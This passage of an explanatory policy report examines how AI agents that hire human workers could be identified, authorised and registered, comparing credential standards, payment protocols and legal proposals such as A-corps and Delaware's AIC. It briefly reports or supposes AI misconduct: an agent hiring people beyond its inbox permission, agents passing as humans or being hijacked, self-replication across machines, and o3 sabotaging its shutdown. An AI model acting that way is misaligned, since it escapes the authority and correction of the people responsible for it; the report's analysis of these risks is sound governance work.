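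The ID would not usually name the user. Chan and colleagues think the user's identity may belong in the ID only when the stakes are high, and that perhaps only the authorities should see that information. So the worker might learn which vendor supplies her manager but not who owns Harbour Goods. Knowing the vendor would still help an investigator. In the Hugging Face break-in, an ID attached automatically to every request could have pointed to OpenAI immediately.

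In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user's AI agent creates several more agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could often identify them by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

They name crowdwork platforms among the services where an ID might be worth requiring, because an AI that can persuade people to do things can have much more effect on the world. But they recommend only limited experiments, and would let AI systems without IDs keep using services, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests.

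### How would the firm authorise its AI manager?

An ID for an AI agent shows little about what its user has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a permission that the user signs. The proposal builds on two widely used standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without knowing their airline password. OpenID Connect extends OAuth so that one company can confirm to another who has logged in.

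In Case A, their method would work like this:

1. A manager at the firm logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for her account. The provider may know her only by an email address, or may have checked an official document. It would also need to confirm that she can act for the firm.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, and the AI agent receives an ID of its own.
3. She signs a permission. It might let the AI agent hire up to three freelancers and spend $300 a month on storage until 31 March. The permission refers to both her ID and the AI agent's, so another AI agent can't use it.
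4. The AI agent presents the permission when it opens a client account on the work platform.
5. The platform checks the signatures, whether the permission has expired or the firm has withdrawn it, and whether it covers hiring. It keeps a record and publishes the job.

The wording of the permission matters because ordinary software can enforce a limit of $300 but not an instruction to rent "only what we need". South and colleagues therefore put most weight on strict rules about which accounts, files and tools the AI agent can reach. An AI could translate the manager's plain English into such rules for her to check before signing.

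The check also doesn't show how well the AI agent will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of what an AI agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. If an outsider hijacked the AI manager with a malicious message, the manager's permission would still be valid.

### Where does the proof stop?

After the fifth step, the platform knows that an AI agent is acting for a verified firm. The worker still sees only a client profile and a manager's name. She learns nothing from the credential unless the platform shows her what it has checked.

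The platform could fix this fairly easily by showing a line such as "AI agent acting for Harbour Goods Ltd, authorised until 31 March", with a link to the signed record. The worker could then send the link to the landlord. A screenshot would be much weaker evidence, because anyone can edit one.

The firm has allowed its AI agent to rent storage, but that doesn't necessarily let the worker sign a rental agreement in the firm's name. She would need a further permission, passed to her by the AI agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect standard, describes how to check a chain of permissions like this. Whoever passes on a permission must consent to doing so and cannot pass on more than they hold. The extension was designed for AI agents that hand tasks to other AI agents, but the same logic could extend to a human at the end of the chain.

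She would have good reason to pass the proof on, because if she signed openly for a real firm, she normally would not owe the rent herself. Even if she signed in her own name, the record would help show that she was the firm's agent.

South and colleagues hope that third parties who can check a permission will have less need to rely on whether the principal made it look as if he had given it. But third parties can only check a permission if they know there is one to check, and the storage-unit landlord doesn't.

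The firm might also want to keep some details private. Another standard, the World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials, lets the holder reveal part of a record and withhold the rest. The worker could show the landlord the firm's name and the expiry date but not the budget, since revealing it would weaken her position if she negotiated the rent.

### Would it work in Cases B and C?

An expiry date would be particularly useful in Case B. If the founder's permission lasted three months, the AI agent would lose its client account unless he signed again. He might renew it without reading anything. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive too many approval requests tend to click "allow" automatically. Even so, signing again would make it harder for him to claim that he had forgotten about the business.

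In Case C, the user who asked an AI agent to tidy his inbox might have signed a genuine permission to use his email. A platform that read it would see that it didn't cover hiring and should refuse to open the account. This protection fails if the agent can sign for him, for example because it controls the computer that holds his signing key. A valid signature would then show only that something used the key. Requiring his fingerprint or face for each new permission would make it much harder for the agent to sign without him.

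A valid permission also doesn't establish who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes technical authorisation, which current protocols can establish, from whether anyone validly granted the legal authority. A junior employee at the firm might have the right password but no authority to hire anybody. The platform's check would succeed, but a court would still have to ask whether the firm had made it look as if she had that authority.

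### What has been built since?

Existing digital credentials mostly provide parts of a system for linking an AI agent to a responsible person. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an AI agent from its creation to its removal. The most mature standards identify a running program to other programs. OAuth works well when one user gives one AI agent permission, but nobody had deployed a standard way to trace a permission through several AI agents back to a human. They cite a figure that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities. The rest let agents use shared access keys or an employee's login, so activity records may name the wrong person or no particular person.

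The OpenID Foundation is the non-profit body behind OpenID Connect. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) concludes that existing standards work well when an AI agent stays within one organisation or a user connects it to their own accounts. They work less well when the agent moves between organisations or runs for a long time without the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which some AI agents post jobs on RentAHuman, has adopted OAuth for checking permissions. But MCP has also let software register itself with a service automatically, and South criticises this for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people expected more from identity systems for AI agents than anyone had yet put in place.

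NIST's own programme is at an early stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes to show companies how to identify their AI agents, limit what they can do and link their actions to a human. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments on a "potential" project in mid-November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

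The programme would probably help with Case A's internal records. A firm that followed it could tell which of its AI agents had hired the worker and which employee had approved the hire. The programme would do little for outsiders, because Booth and colleagues leave AI agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort. For a work platform, nearly every client's AI agent comes from an untrusted source.

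Other bodies are working on the outsider's side of the problem. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passwordless login standards, is looking at ways to tie an AI agent's login to its user's identity, but NIST describes this as "still in early phases". *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) also mentions GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers. These could help with the first step in Case A because they show which company a person claims to represent.

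The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed identifying AI agents in several groups at its meeting in San Francisco, including a session on tracing how agents use the authority people give them. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people want to identify AI agents at all, and what identifying them means for those they act for. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

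### "Know your agent" at the checkout

Payment and identity companies call their checks on AI agents "know your agent", after the "know your customer" (KYC) checks. Otsuka and colleagues cite Vouched, whose product extends customer checks to software. They found that such products use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so one service may not recognize a credential that another accepts.

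The card networks have an advantage here, because shops already trust them:

- **Visa** published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An AI agent signs the messages it sends to an online shop, and the shop can verify that Visa has approved it and see whether it wants to browse or buy.
- **Mastercard** announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It registers AI agents and gives them payment tokens, which replace the card number and are tied to what the cardholder has agreed to.
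- **Google** launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with Mastercard, PayPal and dozens of other companies. The customer signs a "mandate" that states what the AI agent may buy.

A long list of partners at a launch is weak evidence of how many shops run the checks. The designs are sensible for shopping, because a shop mainly needs to know that the AI agent isn't a malicious bot and that the cardholder approved the purchase.

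Digital credentials wouldn't help the storage-unit landlord, because the worker pays the deposit herself. If the AI agent had booked the unit online with the firm's card, the landlord might have learned that software was involved.

### Does it help to prove that someone is human?

A personhood credential shows that an account holder is a real human without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can prove to a website that her credential is valid without giving her name. In the better designs, two websites can't find out by comparing their records that the same person uses both.

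Personhood credentials make it hard to create thousands of fake accounts, since each account needs a different human. South and colleagues propose combining these credentials with signed permissions, so that a website mainly for humans could admit an AI agent that acts for a verified person.

But the credential shows only that a human obtained it. The founder in Case B could honestly prove that he was human when he opened the client account, then leave the AI agent to use it. He could also lend or sell the credential. Clients on RentAHuman have already offered people a few dollars to pass identity checks, and clients could pay for personhood checks in the same way. Requiring a face scan at every login would make lending less convenient, but someone could still accept payment to scan his face each morning.

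A "verified human" badge could even make matters worse for the worker. She would reasonably think it described her manager, when it described only the person who had opened the account. The landlord might also check the worker's own credential and correctly learn that she was human.

### What about people who don't take part?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. No AI vendor sits between that user and the work platform, so the agent has no ID unless the user attaches one. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. That would help an honest hobbyist, but Let's Encrypt confirms only that an applicant controls a website, not who the applicant is. An AI agent ID that was equally easy to get would probably not identify the person behind the agent either.

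Resold access causes a different problem, because the vendor's records lead to the reseller instead of the final user. For example, a small company might buy access to a commercial model and sell it to Harbour Goods as a "virtual operations manager". Chan and colleagues recognise that the vendor would need its customer's help to pass an ID on to the final user. An honest reseller could tell an investigator who its client was. Someone who resold access through stolen accounts would have no client records or wouldn't hand them over, and the ID might lead to the victim of the theft.

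The simplest way for an AI agent to get around the checks is to look like a human. Many people already give AI agents their passwords, and NIST reports that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from its user. South's white paper adds that AI agents bypass the controls built for software when they operate a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Users who share a password may not be trying to hide anything, since it is often just the quickest way to get the agent working.

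A human can also relay an AI's messages. If the founder's nephew copied each of the AI's instructions into the platform's chat window, the platform would be dealing with a real person and a correctly verified account, and no credential for AI agents would be involved. The worker does the same for her manager when she writes to the landlord, but without knowing it.

### Could platforms refuse AI agents without credentials?

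Digital credentials could link an AI agent to a responsible person. The best way to deal with people who don't take part is for the places where an agent can hire people or spend money to refuse agents without an ID. Nobody would then have to force every user of an open-weight model to obtain one. Chan and colleagues compare this to HTTPS, the system that secures connections to websites. No central authority enforced HTTPS, but it became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites without it.

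The comparison with HTTPS is imperfect because a platform can't always tell whether a client is an AI, whereas a browser can always tell whether a website uses HTTPS. A platform that refuses only the AI agents it recognises will mostly turn away those that disclose they are AI. To catch the others, it would have to make every client prove they are human, and a person paid to stand in for an AI could still get through.

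Checking everyone can harm people who have done nothing wrong. An identity provider such as Google could see which services each user's AI agent visited and build a detailed picture of that user's life. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, though this makes the system more complicated. Chan and colleagues worry that governments could force companies to reveal who was behind an ID, and that services might use the information to rank people and unfairly exclude some of them. People who run their own models, or who don't have a passport or a recent phone, could be locked out or pushed towards a large vendor.

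These drawbacks are a good reason not to demand credentials for reading a website or posting a comment, but a credential requirement is easier to justify for an account that hires people. A work platform could require every client to name a legal person who will pay, whether or not an AI runs the account. The platform could enforce this rule without detecting AI agents, and the rule would affect far fewer people than one that covered all internet users. A client with a sensitive errand, such as collecting her belongings from a violent partner's home, could ask the platform to keep her name from the worker and release it only if she didn't pay or the police needed it.

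A rule like this would be better at revealing who is responsible than at revealing the AI. If the firm in Case A gave its correct name, the worker would know whom to bill, but the firm could still say that a human manager ran the account, and the platform might never find out.

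## Would registering AI agents or AI-run companies close the gaps?

Registration would close some of the gaps. If every AI agent had to be registered, and work platforms had to turn away unregistered ones, the platform that lists Harbour Goods could find out that an AI runs the client account and that an identifiable person answers for it. The worker would learn this too if the platform told her. The landlord probably wouldn't, because he deals with a human who has nothing to register. No government seems to require AI agents in general to register yet, so the most detailed designs are academic proposals.

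Registration would add a public record and legal consequences to the technical credentials engineers are already developing. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) includes registration in the legal infrastructure that makes it possible to apply other rules to AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that people take for granted the systems that identify human agents in a market economy, and that AI agents have no equivalent.

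### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it appeared in a public record, as with land.

If Harbour Goods were an A-corp, it would work like this:

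1. The founder registers the company, names himself as its owner and puts some money into it.
2. He gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money and sign contracts for it.
3. The AI manager gives other AIs narrower permissions. One might look for storage units without being able to pay for them, and another might spend up to $100.
4. When any of these AIs acts for the company, it presents a digital certificate. A bank or platform checks the certificate against a national registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.

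An act with a valid certificate binds the company, even if the AI behind it misused its permission. Without the certificate, the company has "as far as law is concerned, done nothing". Checking for a certificate would settle many disputes about authority in a fraction of a second, but the rule could also hurt the worker. If the AI manager sent her an ordinary text message, with no certificate, asking her to rent the unit, the company could argue that it had never asked her. Today that message would be good evidence against the company. A fair rule would have to let people rely on messages from an account that the company had opened.

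### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity for AI. Thin identity ties an AI's act to a human. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents by grouping those that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the ones that caused the harm.

They don't think thin identity is enough, because no owner can watch every decision an AI makes, and people use AI agents so they don't have to. They say it would be strange if the law could punish only the owner, just as it would be if the law could punish only Walmart when an employee goes on a murderous rampage.

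Telling AIs apart is difficult, however. In one example, a user asks an AI to fix a slow internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the rest count as one AI agent or dozens.

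A second example shows why the count matters. Anna and Betty are twins, and whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

The A-corp is meant to make such counting unnecessary. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the company would own both. The AI holding the main key would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If it chose badly, the others would spend the company's money on their own goals and the company would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals.

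This prediction is about a kind of company that nobody has formed, and it relies partly on badly run companies failing. Each failure could leave someone like the worker unpaid.

### Why not leave it to the market?

Businesses might come to prefer AI agents that act through a registered company, because such a company has assets and a reputation. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this wouldn't be enough:

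- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it.
- An AI can lie about belonging to a registered company.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, want secrecy too.
- Others would rather not know, because checking takes time and may cost them business.

The proposal would eventually require AI agents to act through a registered company when they take economically significant actions, and would require businesses and platforms to check that they do. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

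The duty to check is probably the more important of the two. An unregistered AI with no known owner is hard to punish, but a work platform has an address and money.

### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering the AI agents themselves and rewarding people for registering them. Basic registration gives an AI agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a legal status with defined attributes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, these attributes include what the AI agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer receives legal protections. Werbach's incentive is limited liability, which a court could take away from someone who abused it.

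Full registration also requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the registrant doesn't pay. A program on a blockchain would hold the bond, and a contract that both people and software can read would set out how to resolve disputes. Werbach hopes the register would give insurers enough information to create a market in AI insurance, which would encourage more people to register without a government mandate.

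The bond is the best part of this plan for the worker, because she could claim her pay from it even if the founder never answered her messages. But the plan appeals mostly to people who think they could be sued, and someone who wanted to stay hidden would have no reason to register. A founder can already limit his liability by forming an ordinary LLC, so registration would have to be cheap or offer him something more.

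### A register of what each AI agent may do

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties every AI agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. The agent would be registered as an object, much like a vehicle, not as a company. Its first document, the "Genesis Contract", would record who created it, what authority that person gave it and in what circumstances. Registering an agent after it has started acting is worse, because there would be no record of who authorised what it had already done.

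Software would compare each significant act with these documents before it happened. If the AI agent tried to exceed its authority, the software would block the act or refer it to a human. Werbach's remedies, by contrast, mostly come afterwards, through the bond or a dispute procedure.

A check in advance would work well if the AI manager at Harbour Goods tried to pay for a storage unit itself. It would work less well if the manager asked the worker to rent one, because the software would have to recognise that a friendly text message commits someone to a rental agreement.

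A government could run the register or accredit an independent operator, but no AI company could vouch for its own AI agents. One company, Nooriam, developed the technical protocols and currently maintains them. The proposal suggests that an independent standards body could take over their maintenance, which seems necessary if a whole economy will depend on them.

Participating businesses would refuse to supply unregistered AI agents with computing power, payments or data. The proposal applies this refusal even to AIs that copy themselves. It cites a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. A register can't stop such an AI from breaking into computers, but it could make earning money harder for the AI. This works better the more businesses take part.

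| | A-corp | Werbach's tiers | *Law at the Speed of AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register? | Anyone whose AI agent takes significant public actions, through a company | Nobody, but registration brings legal protection | Anyone whose AI agent does something consequential |
| What does the public see? | The company and what its AIs may do; perhaps its owners | An identifier, and more details at the higher tiers | A record without names |
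| Who checks? | Businesses and platforms | Insurers, courts and people who deal with the AI agent | Software at each participating organisation |
| What happens to an unregistered AI agent? | Businesses must refuse it or risk liability | It can carry on without the protections | Participants refuse it |

The "perhaps" in the table reflects a tension in the A-corp proposal. Arbel and colleagues want the register to link AI actions publicly to known humans, but they write that a certificate needn't reveal the owner to an ordinary customer. They compare it to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank keeps the cardholder's details. With this version or the nameless record, the worker might know that somebody was responsible but still need a court or the police to find out who.

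### What would change for Harbour Goods?

In Case A, the platform would learn under either compulsory scheme that an AI runs the firm's account, which the firm can keep secret today. Under Werbach's scheme, the platform would learn this only if the firm chose to register.

The A-corp might make it harder for the worker to collect her pay, though. If the firm moved its AI manager into an A-corp, the A-corp would owe her wages instead of the firm, and its owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had underfunded it. Firms can already limit their liability by using a subsidiary, but a law that required a separate company for AI agents would make this much more common.

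In Case B, existing records would usually lead to the founder anyway. The new schemes would add other things:

- As the owner of an A-corp, he would have a company with money that the worker could sue.
- With Werbach's full registration, there would be a bond.
- Under *Law at the Speed of AI*, an act beyond the AI manager's authority would stop or wait for a human decision. The founder would have to start reading his messages again or see his business stall.

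Case C would change most under the A-corp plan. An AI couldn't form an A-corp without a human owner. Suppose the AI used one that belonged to a user who had asked it to tidy his inbox. If its permission covered only email, the AI would fail the platform's check and couldn't hire anyone. If its permission was broader, the worker could claim her pay from the A-corp, even though the user had never heard of her. He would normally lose only the money in the company. That seems fairer to both of them than the present law, which is uncertain.

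Under the proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the AI agent's record would lead back to the user, and its documents would show that he hadn't authorised it to hire anyone. Werbach's plan would do little in Case C, because nobody would have registered the AI agent.

The two compulsory schemes, like digital credentials, don't catch an AI agent that passes for a human. The three designs also would not help the landlord, because none of them requires the worker to pass on what she knows about her client.

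### False owners and foreign registers

A stand-in could register an AI agent as easily as a company. If a court took an A-corp's money, a poor stand-in wouldn't mind much, because none of it was hers.

The A-corp has a partial safeguard against stand-in owners. Arbel and colleagues note that a human owner might take all the company's assets as dividends and close it down. Anyone who registered a stranger as the owner would therefore give that stranger a claim to everything the business earned. This would discourage the use of stand-ins more at rich companies than at small ones like Harbour Goods, and it would be less effective if the real controller could empty the account first.

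The founder could also register abroad, in a country that requires little information, as LoPucki expected would happen with software-controlled companies. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to things an AI business needs, especially American customers and computing power. Countries could recognise each other's registrations if they met minimum standards.

That should work for a business that sells through large platforms and rents its computers from a well-known company. It wouldn't reach a foreign client that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and pays people in stablecoins through a foreign website.

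### Would a fine deter an AI?

Arbel and colleagues argue that fines could deter an AI agent, without assuming that it feels fear or wants anything in the human sense. An AI agent changes its plan when one route becomes slow or expensive. A fine makes lawbreaking more expensive, and an agent that lost all its money couldn't buy the computing power it runs on. A capable agent that knew this would avoid the fine for the same reason it avoids a blocked website.

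They built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again.

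The tests suggest that a model's behavior can depend on what it is told about the consequences for itself. But they are weak evidence that a fine would deter a model, because small changes in wording also changed the results, and a model that sabotages its shutdown is already ignoring one kind of control.

Some failures have nothing to do with incentives. Luna, the AI shop manager, lost track of its attendance policy. A fine wouldn't have improved Luna's memory, though it might have persuaded Andon Labs to improve it. An AI agent with a single task and no plans afterwards would have little use for the money a court could take from it. A company that is nearly bankrupt has little left to lose, whether a human or an AI runs it.

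Penalties may therefore be more useful for compensating people than for deterring AIs. Even if a fine doesn't deter the AI, the worker can still be compensated, but only if the company has enough money to pay her.

### Would registration give AIs too much power?

An A-corp would let AIs control property that the law recognises and protects. If such companies prospered, they could come to hold a large share of the economy. An AI might also behave well until its company was rich and then turn against people.

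In response to the first concern, Arbel and colleagues say they expect AI to produce much of the economy's wealth in any case, and think that without A-corps it might go to the few companies that own the technology. A government can tax registered companies and share out the money. In response to the second, they say that AIs that want resources would otherwise acquire them less visibly. They add that A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have a reason to help stop any A-corp that turned against it.

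These replies are reasonable, but they depend on voters and courts staying more powerful than companies. Rich companies already lobby against taxes and regulation, and AI-run ones could do the same. The argument that many companies would check each other is also weaker if most of them run on the same few models and make the same mistakes.

Another objection is that legal personality doesn't produce accountability on its own. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace", but an AI agent can act without one.

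The A-corp only partly answers this objection. It always has an owner to locate and question, but that owner needn't run anything and may know as little as the founder in Case B. The other two designs treat the AI agent as an object that somebody is responsible for, so they don't rely on turning it into a company.

Some scholars would change existing law instead. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of Maarten Herbosch, who thinks AI agents require only targeted changes to the law on compensation for harm. Such changes could make it easier to win a case, but the injured person would still have to find someone to sue.

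### What would it cost small users?

A large firm could register a thousand AI agents without much trouble. A freelancer who uses one to answer emails might have to record what it is authorized to do, pay a fee and keep the record up to date. If she made a mistake, platforms might refuse her agent while accepting those of large competitors.

One A-corp could cover many AIs, which would help, and people who bought things themselves would not have to show anything new. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, describes a looser system in which each business decides how much to check. A business might ignore an AI agent's identity for a small purchase, but ask what the agent is allowed to do, or whom it represents, before accepting a large money transfer.

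That is sensible for shopping, but it leaves out the people Arbel and colleagues worry about, such as those who prefer not to know. Requiring every client to name a legal person who will pay would help the worker more than a register with a long list of permissions, and would cost the client less.

### Has any government proposed a register?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used to hire people, to register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into use. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this database doesn't control what a system later does and probably leaves out most AI agents. An officer who looked up the AI manager's software would find the company that made it but no link to Harbour Goods.

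In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It would require anyone to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, before providing an AI agent that acts for users on large online platforms. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or an approved certifier would have to review each registration within 180 days. The FTC could also remove providers that broke the rules from the register, and platforms could block AI agents whose providers hadn't registered.

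The penalties could be large because the FTC could seek them for each user affected, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presented the bill in July as part of a wider package. The bill doesn't seem to have become law.

The bill's main purpose is to give people's AI agents access to large platforms, so it would do little for the worker. It covers only platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers, and RentAHuman is far smaller. The register would usually name the company that supplies the AI, not the business that uses it. The AI agent would have to keep records of what it did, but only its user would have a right to see them. A person who ran an AI agent only for herself would also count as a provider and have to register, which is the burden on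 small users that critics of registration fear.

Delaware may go further and create a company for AIs to run. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution telling the state's AI commission to design a test programme for AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). A year later the Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, which leads the project's work with industry, described the result, which they call an artificial intelligence company, or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, 2026).

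An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business. The AIC would have a single owner, a person or an entity, who would have to keep enough money in it. The owner would be personally liable for the AIC's debts only after failing to do so or after using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The AIC would keep a log of its activities. Officials would decide which companies to admit and could suspend or close them, and the programme would end after 30 months.

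This programme resembles the A-corp but is optional, so an AI agent could stay out of it and keep working through an ordinary LLC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that unless the United States gives such businesses a legal way to operate, they will move abroad and onto anonymous networks. That may be true of founders who want legal protection, but people who want to hide can already do so and would gain nothing from joining.

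Lawyers have also questioned the protection for owners. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and reports that the law blogger Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work. Spotlight Delaware reported that lawmakers were likely to introduce the bill in 2027.

The programme's best feature for the worker is a duty to tell "counterparties" that they are dealing with an authorised test company, when the test will end and how to complain. But a June draft for the Delaware General Assembly (2026) defines a counterparty as an "entity", and its list of entities includes companies, trusts and governments but not individuals. Unless another part of the bill covers freelancers, Harbour Goods would have to disclose its status to the work platform but not to the worker.
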